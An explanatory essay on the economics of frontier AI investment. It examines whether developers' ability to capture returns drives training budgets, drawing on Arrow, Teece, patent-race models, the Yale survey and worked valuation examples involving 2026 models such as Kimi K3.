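# Does the ability to capture returns drive frontier AI investment, and would weakening it slow development?

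## What it means to capture the returns from an AI model

Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep as profit. Economists use it to explain why firms do or do not invest in research, including research on drugs, semiconductors and software. It matters for AI because a few companies spend billions of dollars on models that rivals can approach within months. If those companies invest because they expect to keep part of the models' value, then reducing the share they can keep might lead them to invest less, and AI might advance more slowly, though any step in this reasoning could be wrong.

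In the summer of 2026, the US developer Anthropic was selling its Claude Fable 5 model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 at $3 and $15. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the two. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's token prices understate its cost because it uses far more tokens than most models to reach an answer, but the full set of tests still cost $2,437 to run on K3 against $5,631 on Fable 5. K3 was also less than half as fast. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the model itself for anyone to download eleven days after the launch. Anthropic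 and its investors then had to decide how much to spend on the next model.

Fable 5 and K3 were both frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Much of the cost of such models is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run them. Taboga cites estimates of about $79 million in compute to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both now several generations old.

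### Why knowledge is hard to sell and keep

The developer's difficulty in capturing returns predates AI. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to trade. Information is expensive and risky to produce but costs almost nothing to pass on. Once it is sold on the open market, the first buyer can reproduce it and resell it in competition with the seller. Finding that first buyer is also hard, because people can't judge what information is worth before they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay.

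Legal protection helps only in part, because using information productively is, in Arrow's words, "bound to reveal it, at least in part", and employees carry what they know to their next job. Arrow gave the example of a laboratory whose discovery that a metal resists heat prompts a second inventor to test chemically related metals. In principle, the second inventor and everyone who later profits from the second discovery should pay the first inventor, but no workable patent law could enforce those payments.

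Private firms will invest too little in research, especially basic research, because they keep only part of the proceeds. But once the knowledge exists, it is most efficient to share it with everyone for the cost of transmission, so a firm that keeps it to itself leaves it underused. Economists call knowledge a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and its producer struggles to exclude people who do not pay.

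Richard Nelson, who worked on the same problems at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made arguments on both sides. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, surveyed the literature and stressed that perceived profit opportunities strongly motivate invention, which implies that removing the profit would reduce invention. But Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still held, as he had in another 1959 paper, that patents on basic scientific findings would be bad for technology. Progress needs many people trying competing ideas, and an owner who controls an input to research can decide who gets to try. Stronger protection could therefore slow a field down, depending on what it protects. In the later essay, Nelson also regretted treating research as a gamble with known odds, when researchers often cannot imagine the path a technology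 will take. The same caution applies to any account in which an AI developer works out the return on a model and sets the budget to match.

Some of the knowledge behind a trained model is much easier to keep from competitors than the rest. The company can keep the model on its own servers and sell only its answers. Arrow thought a monopoly on information could survive without legal protection only if the owner used the information and never sold it, and this arrangement comes close. It also removes much of the buyer's problem of judging information before paying for it, since a customer can try a model for a few cents. Methods are harder to keep because, as 心怡 observes, the core designs come from public papers and top researchers move among a handful of firms.

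A spillover is knowledge from one firm's research that benefits others who did not pay for it. Moonshot, for instance, described part of K3's design, a technique called Kimi Delta Attention, in a public paper that any competitor can read. Moonshot also drew on shared knowledge. *Kimi K3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, traces a closely related design, the Gated Delta Network, from its introduction in late 2024, through work that owed much to universities, to frontier models by mid-2026.

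Competitors can also learn from a model's answers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A company that collects thousands of Fable 5's worked solutions to coding problems and trains its own model on them is distilling Fable 5, and it pays only for the answers. This is an almost literal case of Arrow's point that using information reveals it.

Some developers release open weights, which means they publish a trained model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, 2.8 trillion of them in K3) so that anyone can download and run the model. They can still earn money from it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that Alibaba releases weights and still charges customers for hosting and running the same models on its cloud. Over time, though, the shared tools that develop around an open model can also make it easier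 for customers to move to a competitor.

### What the developer keeps, and for how long

Appropriability is the share of a model's value that its developer keeps. Suppose a coding model saves a software firm $100 a month. The developer charges $20 and spends $8 on the compute to serve that customer, so it keeps $12, and appropriability is 12 per cent before training costs. If a rival's offer then forces the price down to $12, the developer keeps $4 and the customer keeps $88 instead of $80. Appropriability falls to 4 per cent, although the model still saves the firm $100 a month.

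How long the $20 price lasts depends partly on the imitation lag, the time between a frontier model's release and a rival's release of one about as capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about four months between the best closed models and open-weight models that can handle tasks of similar length. How long the price lasts also depends on complementary assets, which are what an innovator needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as computing power, distribution and customer ties. The economist David Teece put these assets at the centre of the theory of who profits from innovation. Moonshot had a strong model but too few chips. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand exceeded its capacity within three days and it stopped taking new subscriptions. Meta lacked other assets when it released its own frontier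 model, Muse Wonder, that autumn. Patience (2026) noted in *Patience on AI* that the company has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it through.

When one developer loses revenue, another often gains it. Business stealing is profit that a new product takes from rivals' products without adding to the total. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) looked for evidence of this in weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. The median frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the share that such models lost over their first year. The market's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so the loss in dollars was much smaller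 than the loss in share. OpenRouter's customers are also the ones who can switch most easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts, which the marketplace does not cover, probably switch more slowly.

The same data illustrate elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. When a developer raised a model's price by one per cent, the model's share of use eventually fell by about 0.9 per cent, though anything from 0.4 to 1.5 per cent is plausible.

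### From returns to capability

The claim that weakening developers' ability to capture returns slows AI depends on three linked effects. A policy or a rival changes the returns that a developer captures, the change in returns alters what the developer spends, and the change in spending alters how fast capability rises. The elasticities at each step multiply, so a large fall in profits can slow progress only slightly. In a hypothetical example, a cheap rival cuts expected returns by 20 per cent. If spending has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to returns, it falls by about 10 per cent. If the pace of progress has an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to spending, progress then slows by about 3 per cent.

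Weakening developers' ability to capture returns would slow development only if they came to expect lower earnings. Lower prices do not guarantee that, because cheaper models attract new uses, and a thinner margin on much larger sales can bring in more money. But a rival can reduce a developer's earnings even without winning its customers. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes open-weight models as a ceiling on what the leading developers can charge, because switching provider takes only a configuration change. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) raises the possibility that developers will keep their best models private and use them to run their own software businesses, which would prevent rivals from distilling the models and might restore the returns. The returns that matter for investment are those expected on the next model, since the money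 for the current one has already been spent.

Weaker capture slows development only if lower expected returns then reduce spending. Interconnects describes two ways this could happen: thinner margins leave less profit to reinvest, and investors who expect a company to be worth less in the end put less into its next funding round. Both assume that the spending is motivated by profit. As one commenter suggested under the forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a government might instead believe that the first country to gain a large enough lead in AI will dominate the others. It would then keep spending regardless of margins. Profit-seeking companies could also respond to lower returns by spending more. A developer whose lead lasts four months can accept the loss or try to gain the next lead sooner. Spillovers also affect spending in both directions. They lower the return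 on a firm's own research, but the firm needs capable researchers of its own to use what others discover.

Last, the budget cut has to fall on work that advances the frontier, and it must not be offset by other gains. Moonshot credited changes in design, data and training methods with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into capability. Gains of that size could offset a sizeable budget cut, but they may not be available to a company at the frontier. Interconnects attributes part of the Chinese developers' low spending to catching up being cheaper than breaking new ground, so K3 is weak evidence that Anthropic could have built Fable 5 on Moonshot's budget.

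### Three outcomes, and two kinds of speed

If a cheap rival or a new policy cut into Anthropic's profits, developers everywhere might put less into their most ambitious models, and the best available capability might rise more slowly.

Another possibility is that Google, a Chinese company or a state might continue the same work. In a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought that a world dominated by open-weight models could end with governments providing AI as public infrastructure. Ball recalled that, while Ball was in government, people lobbied for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

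The remaining possibility is that the pace of development stays the same and only the division of profits changes. Taboga argues for a version of this, in which open-weight models move profits to other parts of the industry without removing them. Running K3 at full strength takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars, as Semafor noted, so Nvidia can gain when Anthropic loses a sale.

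A fall in Anthropic's margins is consistent with all of these. Telling them apart requires adding up spending on frontier work across every developer and funder, then looking at the best model available from anyone. Whoever is ahead sets the frontier, so one company's retreat slows progress only if nobody else takes its place.

Frontier speed, or how fast the best available capability rises, is also different from diffusion, or how fast existing capability spreads to users and firms. One measure of frontier speed is the length of the tasks that leading closed models can complete about half the time, which has been doubling roughly every five and a half months, according to Mozilla's figures. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) gives an example of diffusion, in which the software company SmartBear was testing whether to send some of its requests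 to cheaper open-weight models.

The spread of existing models can speed up while the development of new ones slows down. Publishing a strong model's weights makes it available to firms that would never have paid Anthropic's prices, but it may also reduce what Anthropic can raise for its next model. These two speeds correspond to Arrow's two conclusions. Interconnects welcomes the combination, arguing that it gives society more time to solve the problems of new capabilities. Someone mainly worried about misuse of existing models would have reason to dislike it.

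### Who asks, and why

Some people ask this question because they want AI to slow down. The forum post *[Idea to reduce investment in large training runs]* starts from OpenAI's annual losses, which investors cover only if they expect the company to eventually charge more than the cost of compute. The post proposes free software that makes it trivial to swap one company's model for another's, so that developers would compete on price and large training runs would look like a worse investment. The author accepts that this could speed up commercial adoption a little. A 2020 forum question, *What would be the consequences of commoditizing AI*, had already suggested that there might be less AI research if AI became a commodity.

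People who want faster progress reason from the same premise. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's argument that developers have only a few months after a release to earn their money before margins shrink, so every week a government delays a model does harm. Not everyone who favours speed wants to protect those margins, and a public dispute began in July 2026 over whether open weights themselves slow AI down. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, drew a different lesson from K3, which he thought strengthened the case against regulating American developers.

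Others care mostly about who gets the money. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many companies, defends open weights because competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". The signatories also have their own gains in mind. Microsoft and Nvidia sell cloud services and chips, and 心怡 points out that both do better when models are cheap and widely used. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, finds it just as easy to trace OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposition to open models to their valuations. OpenAI signed the letter a day after observers noticed that its name was missing, and Anthropic is not among the signatories.

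## How expected profit and rivals set a training budget

A developer with no rivals would estimate what a model would earn over its life, then raise the training budget until an extra dollar of spending would bring in only one more dollar. Rivals reduce what a new model earns, but they also reduce what the developer earns if it doesn't release a new one, and that can be a reason to spend more.

### What a model is worth

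A model's gross profit is its revenue minus the cost of serving its customers, before any training cost. After launch this profit shrinks as rivals take market share and grows as the market grows. Later profit is also worth less to the developer today, because investors want a return while they wait. If all of this happens at steady rates, the model's value at launch is

value = initial yearly gross profit × (1 − e^(−kT)) / k

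T is the number of years the developer sells the model, and k is the discount rate plus the rate at which the model's market share decays, minus the market's growth rate. The part after the multiplication sign is a number of years, so if it is 0.5, all the profit the model will ever earn is worth six months of profit at the launch rate.

Zhang and colleagues estimate from OpenRouter's sales data that a frontier model's share decays at a continuous rate of about 3.2 log points a year, which leaves it with 4 per cent of its initial share after a year. They put the market's growth at about 2.5 log points a year, which corresponds to the marketplace's twelvefold yearly rise in revenue. Developers stop serving the median model after 16 months. Assuming a discount rate of 0.15, k is 3.2 − 2.5 + 0.15 = 0.85, and the model is worth about 0.80 years of its initial profit. A model that launches at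 $1 billion a year of gross profit is therefore worth about $800 million.

Suppose rivals start copying frontier models faster and the decay rises to 4.2, so that a model loses half its share in under nine weeks instead of eleven. The value falls by 38 per cent, to about 0.49 years. In a market that does not grow, the same change lowers the value by 22 per cent, from 0.30 to 0.23.

| Market growth (log points a year) | Value with decay of 3.2 (years of initial profit) | Value with decay of 4.2 | Fall |
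|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 28% |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 31% |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 38% |

The difference comes from when the profit arrives. Without growth, a model earns most of its profit in its first few months, before faster imitation has had much time to take effect. In a fast-growing market, the model holds a shrinking share of a rising total, so more of its profit comes late. The average dollar of present value arrives about three and a half months after launch without growth and about six and a half months when the market grows at 2.5, so faster decay has roughly twice as long to reduce it. Market growth therefore makes a model more valuable and also exposes a larger fraction of that value to imitators.

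The middle rows probably fit the largest companies better, because OpenAI's total revenue has been growing at about 1.1 log points a year and Anthropic's at about 1.5, well below the marketplace's rate. Steady decay is also a simplification. Zhang and colleagues followed the median model's actual share week by week, with a discount rate of 0.10, and got values from 0.40 years of profit with no market growth to 1.20 years with growth at the marketplace's rate.

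Imitation can also lower prices. Developers of closed models rarely change list prices after launch, so imitation mainly lowers the launch price of the next model, which is the one a developer is budgeting for. Suppose the developer had planned to charge $100 for work that costs $40 to serve, and cheap rivals force it to charge $90. That 10 per cent price cut reduces gross profit by 17 per cent, from $60 to $50. Combined with the faster decay in the example above, the price cut lowers the model's value by 48 per cent instead of 38. Extra customers would make up some of the loss, but there would be few of them if every rival cut its price too.

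Cutting prices to discourage copying may backfire. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) analyses a large developer facing a smaller competitor that can distil its model. When the large developer charges little, the competitor cannot win on price, so it distils more to compete on quality, whereas at a high price it distils less and undercuts the developer. The developer can also discourage copying by threatening to distil its own model into a cheaper product.

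### How the budget follows the value

A larger training budget makes a better model, which earns more, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A simple formula for the gross return is V × C^β, where C is the training budget and β, which is between zero and one, is the elasticity of the return with respect to the budget. V stands for everything that determines what a model of a given quality earns, including the size of the market, the profit margin and the number of years just calculated.

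The developer chooses the budget C that maximises V × C^β − C. One more dollar of budget adds β × V × C^(β−1) to the return, and the developer should stop adding dollars when that equals one dollar. Solving for C gives a best budget of (βV)^(1/(1−β)), which is proportional to V^(1/(1−β)). If β is 0.3, the exponent is about 1.43, so a one per cent fall in V cuts the budget by about 1.43 per cent. The 38 per cent fall in value from the example would cut the budget by 49 per cent, and the 22 per cent fall would cut it by 30 per cent.

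A developer can do better by halving its budget for a model even if the model would still make money at the original budget. If it had planned to spend $1 billion for a gross return of $3.3 billion, a 38 per cent fall in V would still leave a return of about $2.1 billion. But the last dollar spent would bring back only 62 cents, so the developer would do better to cut its budget to about $505 million, where the last dollar again brings back a dollar. Evidence that frontier models remain profitable therefore doesn't show that weaker returns have left budgets unchanged.

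The value of 0.3 is an illustration. The formula also has a built-in bias, because it makes the budget fall by a larger percentage than V whatever β is. Real responses may be much smaller, and economists have measured them most directly in drug research.

The supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers is nearly fixed at any one time. When returns fall across the industry, part of the saving therefore comes from cheaper chips and lower salaries, and the amount of research falls less than spending does. Suppose that doubling the amount of research quadruples its cost, and β is still 0.3. A one per cent fall in V then cuts spending by about 1.2 per cent but research by only about 0.6 per cent.

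Funding limits can also keep lower expected returns from reducing spending. If a developer's best budget is $1 billion but investors will supply only $400 million, a fall in the best budget to $505 million doesn't change what the developer spends. But funding limits can also make spending fall more than it otherwise would, if investors see the lower returns and supply less.

Existing commitments also delay the response. A developer that has signed a multi-year contract for data-centre capacity pays for the chips whether or not it trains on them, so it will keep training until another use, such as renting them out or serving customers, is worth more. Its training budget might therefore barely change for a year or two, then fall when the contracts come up for renewal.

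Finally, a training budget pays for both the model on sale and the data, methods and infrastructure that a developer carries into its next models, a distinction drawn by Zhang and colleagues. A developer's lead in capability closes at only 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, while a single model's market share falls at 3.2. This helps to explain why developers pay for frontier training. At a 60 per cent margin, a model can repay its own training run only if its annualised revenue reaches 2.6 to 3.1 times the training cost within about a month of launch, or around $3 billion for a $1 billion run.

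If half of V came from the carried-forward capability and imitation didn't reduce that half, V would fall by 19 per cent instead of 38, and the budget by 26 per cent instead of 49. Developers don't disclose the real split. The effect on that half also depends on the type of imitation. Distillation copies much of what a particular model can do, but published methods and departing researchers give rivals knowledge that the developer would use in its next model.

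### Racing for a prize

In the calculations so far, rivals only reduce a model's profit. Economists have also modelled rivalry as a race in which several firms seek the same invention and the first to find it takes the reward.

In Loury's (1979) model, each firm pays a lump sum at the start for some chance of success in every later month. When more firms join, the same payment gives each firm a smaller chance of winning, so each spends less. Total spending still rises under certain conditions, and the invention arrives sooner on average. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, so that firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. In their model, each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

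Suppose equally good firms are racing to find an invention worth $100 million to the winner. Each firm expects to win $50 million if there are two firms and $20 million if there are five. A firm that has to commit $30 million at the start would race against one rival but not against four. Suppose instead that each firm spends $5 million a month until one of them finds the invention, which takes six months on average with two firms and 2.4 months with five. Going from two firms to five then cuts each firm's expected cost from $30 million to $12 million, in proportion to its expected winnings. Entering is still worthwhile with five firms, but going slowly is riskier because a rival will probably finish first.

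Training a frontier model combines the two. Compute reserved for a large run resembles Loury's lump sum, but the developer can cut spending on salaries and experiments when the outlook changes.

Weaker appropriability lowers spending in both models by shrinking the prize. It may also let more rivals into the race, and the models differ on how that affects each firm. Neither model includes a firm that loses the race and still profits, which is the usual position of an AI developer with a good copy of somebody else's model. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, added a reward for the winner and a smaller one for imitators, who can copy the invention immediately and for free. Every firm works faster when the winner's reward rises and more slowly when the imitators' reward rises. An open-weight copy of a frontier model pushes spending down through both rewards, since the leader earns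 less and followers get more for free.

Firms still spend something even when imitators earn as much as the winner, because no firm can count on another succeeding. Reinganum also found that the effect of extra rivals on each firm's effort becomes ambiguous once imitation is profitable. In a simple example where the winner and imitators split the market equally, each extra rival reduces every firm's effort.

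Weak returns can also reduce the number of firms. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of these models, reviews John Sutton's argument that an industry with very large sunk costs needs large profits to support each firm, so it will have few firms. *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI developers and their electricity supply, includes a case where the market is too small to support two developers and only one remains. The remaining developer then faces less competition and recovers part of the lost profit. Total spending could still fall, but by less than the budget of the developer that left.

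A race also leads firms to duplicate a lot of each other's work. Gilbert describes a model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in which no firm can exclude others from an invention, so every firm pays to develop its own version. As more firms compete, total research spending rises but each firm achieves a smaller improvement. If AI worked this way, losing one of several developers with similar training programmes would reduce spending by more than it slowed the frontier. Even so, developers may still be investing too little overall. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit a developer takes from rivals by improving its model is about three quarters as large as the benefit users get without paying for it, which implies too little investment if rivals' strategies stay as they are.

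### What the leader has to lose

Arrow also compared the incentives of a monopolist with those of a newcomer. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from its current model, and a better model would earn $130 million a year and make the old one worthless. The developer would gain $30 million a year by building the better model, while a newcomer with no existing profits would gain the full $130 million. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it implies that a firm already making large profits from a product is slow to improve it.

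Cheap imitation of the old model can increase the developer's gain from building a new one. If copies cut the developer's current earnings to $20 million but leave the new model's profit at $130 million, the new model would add $110 million, which gives the developer far more reason to build it quickly. If copies cut both by the same four fifths, the new model would earn $26 million and the developer would gain only $6 million. So weaker appropriability raises the incumbent's spending when it mainly reduces profits from old models, and lowers that spending when imitators catch up with new models just as fast.

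AI developers usually have little profit from older models for a new one to replace. Measured against the growth of the largest developers' revenue, the median frontier model earns 67 to 78 per cent less after a year, mostly because customers move to rivals' newer models. A developer's own newer models take only a tenth to a third of the market share that its older ones lose. There are exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It held over 80 per cent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three quarters of its share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing a successor. But most old profits disappear anyway, so further imitation would mainly reduce what the next model can earn. Gilbert adds that a monopolist can sometimes gain more from a new product than a newcomer would, because it can sell the old and new versions to different customers. AI developers do this by offering a cheap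 model beside an expensive one.

A leader may also spend heavily to keep others out. Gilbert and David Newbery showed this in 1982 with a model in which the firm that spends most on research is certain to win a patent. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million, but if a rival enters, each firm will earn $40 million. Entry would cost the monopolist $60 million and earn the rival only $40 million, so the monopolist will outbid the rival. Fiercer competition after entry strengthens this motive. If each firm would earn only $20 million, the monopolist would pay up to $80 million to keep the rival out.

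This depends on the winner being able to exclude all rivals. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell a patent after winning it, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. Reinganum (1983) treated discovery as uncertain and found that a monopolist spends less than its challenger when the invention would make the old product obsolete. Gilbert notes that the monopolist can still spend more than twice as much as the newcomer if the old product remains a close substitute.

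Frontier AI developers can't keep rivals out that way. Several companies are already near the frontier, and releasing a model gives others something to copy. Pre-emption therefore can't explain much of their spending unless they expect a lead to become permanent at some point. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) explains when that might happen. If only current research affects the chance of success, no firm can pull ahead and everyone competes hard until the end. If research accumulates and its results are certain, a tiny lead can make rivals give up. If results are uncertain, the leader is less secure because a firm that is behind can get lucky and overtake it. A developer that believes its models will soon do most of its research might see AI as closer to the case where research accumulates. It would then spend more on getting ahead than forecasts of next year's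 sales would justify.

### Level rivals and laggards

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined the motives to spend more and to spend less in one model. Firms in the model compete in pairs and improve one step at a time, so at any moment either the two rivals are level or one is ahead.

Suppose a firm one step ahead earns $100 million, level firms earn $40 million each, and a firm one step behind earns nothing. A level firm gains $60 million by moving ahead, and a laggard gains $40 million by catching up. If fiercer competition between level firms cuts their earnings to $10 million each, moving ahead is worth $90 million and catching up only $10 million. Level firms therefore spend more on research, while laggards spend less.

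The balance depends on how often rivals are level. When competition is mild, level firms have little reason to break away, so most industries stay level, and a bit more competition raises innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm breaks away and the laggard has little reason to catch up, so most industries have a leader and a follower, and more competition lowers innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition intensifies, forming an upside-down U. Aghion and colleagues found strong evidence of this shape in data on British firms and their American patents. They also found that the gap between leaders and followers widens with competition, as the model predicted. An earlier version, *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2002), reported that firms under pressure from debt may innovate more, especially where competition is weak.

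For AI, this suggests that the effect of a cheap rival depends on which profit it reduces. A cheap model that trails the frontier by several months reduces the profit from merely matching competitors, which would give frontier developers a stronger reason to get ahead. If the cheap model instead matches the frontier on the day of its release, it also cuts the $100 million the leader hoped for, which weakens the reason to get ahead.

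The value of a temporary lead is partly measurable. In Zhang and colleagues' demand estimates, a model four months of progress ahead of an otherwise identical rival would outsell it by about two and a half to one. Open-weight models trail by roughly four months on Mozilla's figures, so the reward for staying ahead of them is large.

Other results from work on AI suggest that competition mostly weakens the incentive to improve. Under the same demand estimates, with prices held fixed, a rival's improvement makes it less valuable for a developer to improve its own model if that model has less than about 68 per cent of all use on the marketplace, including use of free models. The highest share any model reached was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 47 per cent in February 2025. *Power Couple?* reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Competition between two developers can make revenue rise more slowly with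 capability, and a dominant developer that keeps most of the profits has a stronger incentive to add compute. In the budget formula, competition can therefore lower β as well as V.

### When each model builds on the last

In all of these models, an imitator takes profit from the inventor. In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009), the imitator also makes the next invention more likely. Each invention builds on the one before, and two firms with different approaches are more likely than one to find the next step.

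In an illustrative example that fits their two-firm model, each firm's research costs either $100 million or nothing, with equal chances. One firm working alone succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A firm that gets imitated keeps 40 per cent of the invention's value. If there is only one invention to make, a firm facing the $100 million cost will go ahead only if the invention is worth more than about $714 million. If each invention makes another possible, the threshold falls to about $411 million, because success also gives the firm a chance at later inventions, including those that build on the imitator's work.

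Patents can do harm in this setting because a patent holder can block a rival's follow-on research. Licensing may not prevent this, since the holder doesn't know how much the rival expects to earn and may ask for so much that the research doesn't happen. Under some conditions even the original inventor is better off being imitated, because the gains from faster progress later make up for the profits lost on the current invention.

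A weaker ability to capture returns can still lower spending here. If the imitated firm keeps only 20 per cent of the value instead of 40, the threshold doubles to about $821 million. Spending rises when rivals are free to build on an invention and falls when the inventor's share of the profit shrinks, and a single policy can have both effects. Bessen and Maskin also assume that imitation takes time or needs specialised investment. If imitation were free and instant, inventors would earn nothing and some protection would be essential. In AI, the assumption holds better for published methods, which other developers need skill and compute to use, than for open weights, which many companies can run within days.

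### Openness and the speed of AI development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to AI before the current spending began. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he defined openness as promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He argued that openness would spread existing techniques only slightly faster in the short term, because so much was already public, and that its longer-term effect would depend on who chose to be open.

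A general rule that pushed every developer towards openness would make it harder to profit from new ideas, which might reduce research. But companies would also duplicate less of each other's research, and no one would have to negotiate around patents. Bostrom concluded that there is no general answer to whether such a rule would speed up or slow down progress. A single developer that chose to be more open than its commercial interest required would probably speed up progress, because its choice would not weaken every developer's incentives as a general rule would.

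Bostrom also listed reasons firms would do research even if they could not keep the results to themselves. Copying takes time, so the firm that makes a discovery has a temporary lead. Some firms own assets that a new idea makes more valuable, like a mining company that invents a way to extract hard-to-reach ore it already owns. The best young researchers want to publish because it builds their reputation, so a company that lets them publish finds hiring easier. Firms also do original research to keep up with the field, whether or not they can sell the results, because it builds what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use what others discover.

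These motives protect frontier budgets less than they may seem to. If a temporary lead were the only protection and copies wiped out a model's profit after four months, the model in the worked example would be worth about 0.29 years of initial profit instead of 0.80, a fall of 64 per cent. Absorptive capacity gives followers a reason to spend only while others produce research worth absorbing, so that reason weakens if the leaders cut back. It also gives companies at the frontier less reason to spend, because they have less to absorb. Absorptive capacity probably keeps many companies near the frontier without making any of them pay to move it very far.

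Bostrom's argument about a single open developer also has a gap. It assumes that the money this developer gives up would otherwise have gone to consumption, with no effect on research. But a company that reinvests its profits, or raises money on the promise of them, would have put much of that money into its next model. Its openness also limits what competitors can charge, as Moonshot's did when it published K3, so one company's choice can reduce returns across the industry much as a rule would. Bostrom acknowledged a related possibility, citing a growth model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovation displaces so much commercial research that growth slows.

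Openness could raise spending in one way. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate developers, and Bostrom expected this to make the race closer. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, evenly matched rivals spend the most to get ahead, provided that being ahead is still profitable. Developers in that position would need larger training runs to take the lead. Bostrom worried that a leader in such a close race could not slow down to make its systems safe without losing its lead to a competitor.

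## What protects an AI developer's profits: secrecy, contracts, law and scale

How much of a model's value a developer can keep depends on what stops competitors from copying the model or winning its customers. In two surveys by economists, most of the American manufacturers said they relied less on patents than on secrecy or being first to protect their inventions.

### What manufacturers rely on

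*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reported the results of what became known as the Yale survey. It asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate ways of protecting an invention from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The managers gave separate ratings for new products and new processes (ways of making things).

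| Way of protecting an invention | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Cutting costs through experience | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Secrecy scored higher for processes than for products because a company can hide a production method inside its factory, but it has to advertise a new product and sell it to customers.

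Patents scored much higher in some industries, with product patents averaging 6.5 in drugs and 6.1 in organic chemicals, against 3.4 in computers and 3.6 in communications equipment. Among the 18 most heavily sampled industries, drugs was the only one in which most managers rated product patents above every alternative. Levin and colleagues thought this was because it is easy to check whether two molecules are identical and much harder to show that parts of two complex systems do the same work in the same way. In other industries, the main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally invent around them.

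These ratings are opinions, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. The sample also left out companies without publicly traded securities, so it included few start-ups, which may need patents more because they lack a sales force. But *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) found a similar pattern among 1,478 research laboratories in 1994. In most industries the laboratories emphasised patents least, and secrecy and lead time most. They also used secrecy to protect products far more than companies had at the time of the Yale survey.

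A developer can advertise and sell a language model over the internet without revealing how it was made, but open-weight developers match the best closed models in only about four months. Managers in the Yale survey typically expected a rival to take one to three years to copy a major unpatented product, and to spend more than half of what the inventor had spent on research.

### Who owns what the invention needs

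Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, tries to explain why innovators often earn little from their inventions while customers and imitators benefit. Part of the reason is how easily others can copy the invention, which depends on the technology and on legal protection. The rest depends mostly on who owns the complementary assets needed to bring it to market. When copying is easy, the profits may go to the owners of those assets rather than the inventor. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner, for example, but lost the market to companies such as General Electric, which already had the sales and service networks that hospitals needed.

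A complementary asset gives its owner a lot of power if few companies have it and the invention is useless without it, but little if anyone can rent it. Teece's *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* also considers whether an industry has settled on a dominant design. Until it has, an early innovator may back the wrong design. Afterwards, companies compete more on price and scale, and complementary assets matter more.

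Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied this framework to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They thought the pioneers could keep a good deal of knowledge to themselves for a while, because training a large model takes skills that textbooks don't teach. But they did not expect secrecy or intellectual property to keep competitors out for long. They expected lasting advantages to come from six complementary assets: compute, the infrastructure for serving models, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and feedback from users that improves the model. A few established companies would control these assets, and newcomers would mostly build applications on those companies' models. They thought the best hope of avoiding this was a "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, that gave its models away to weaken its competitors.

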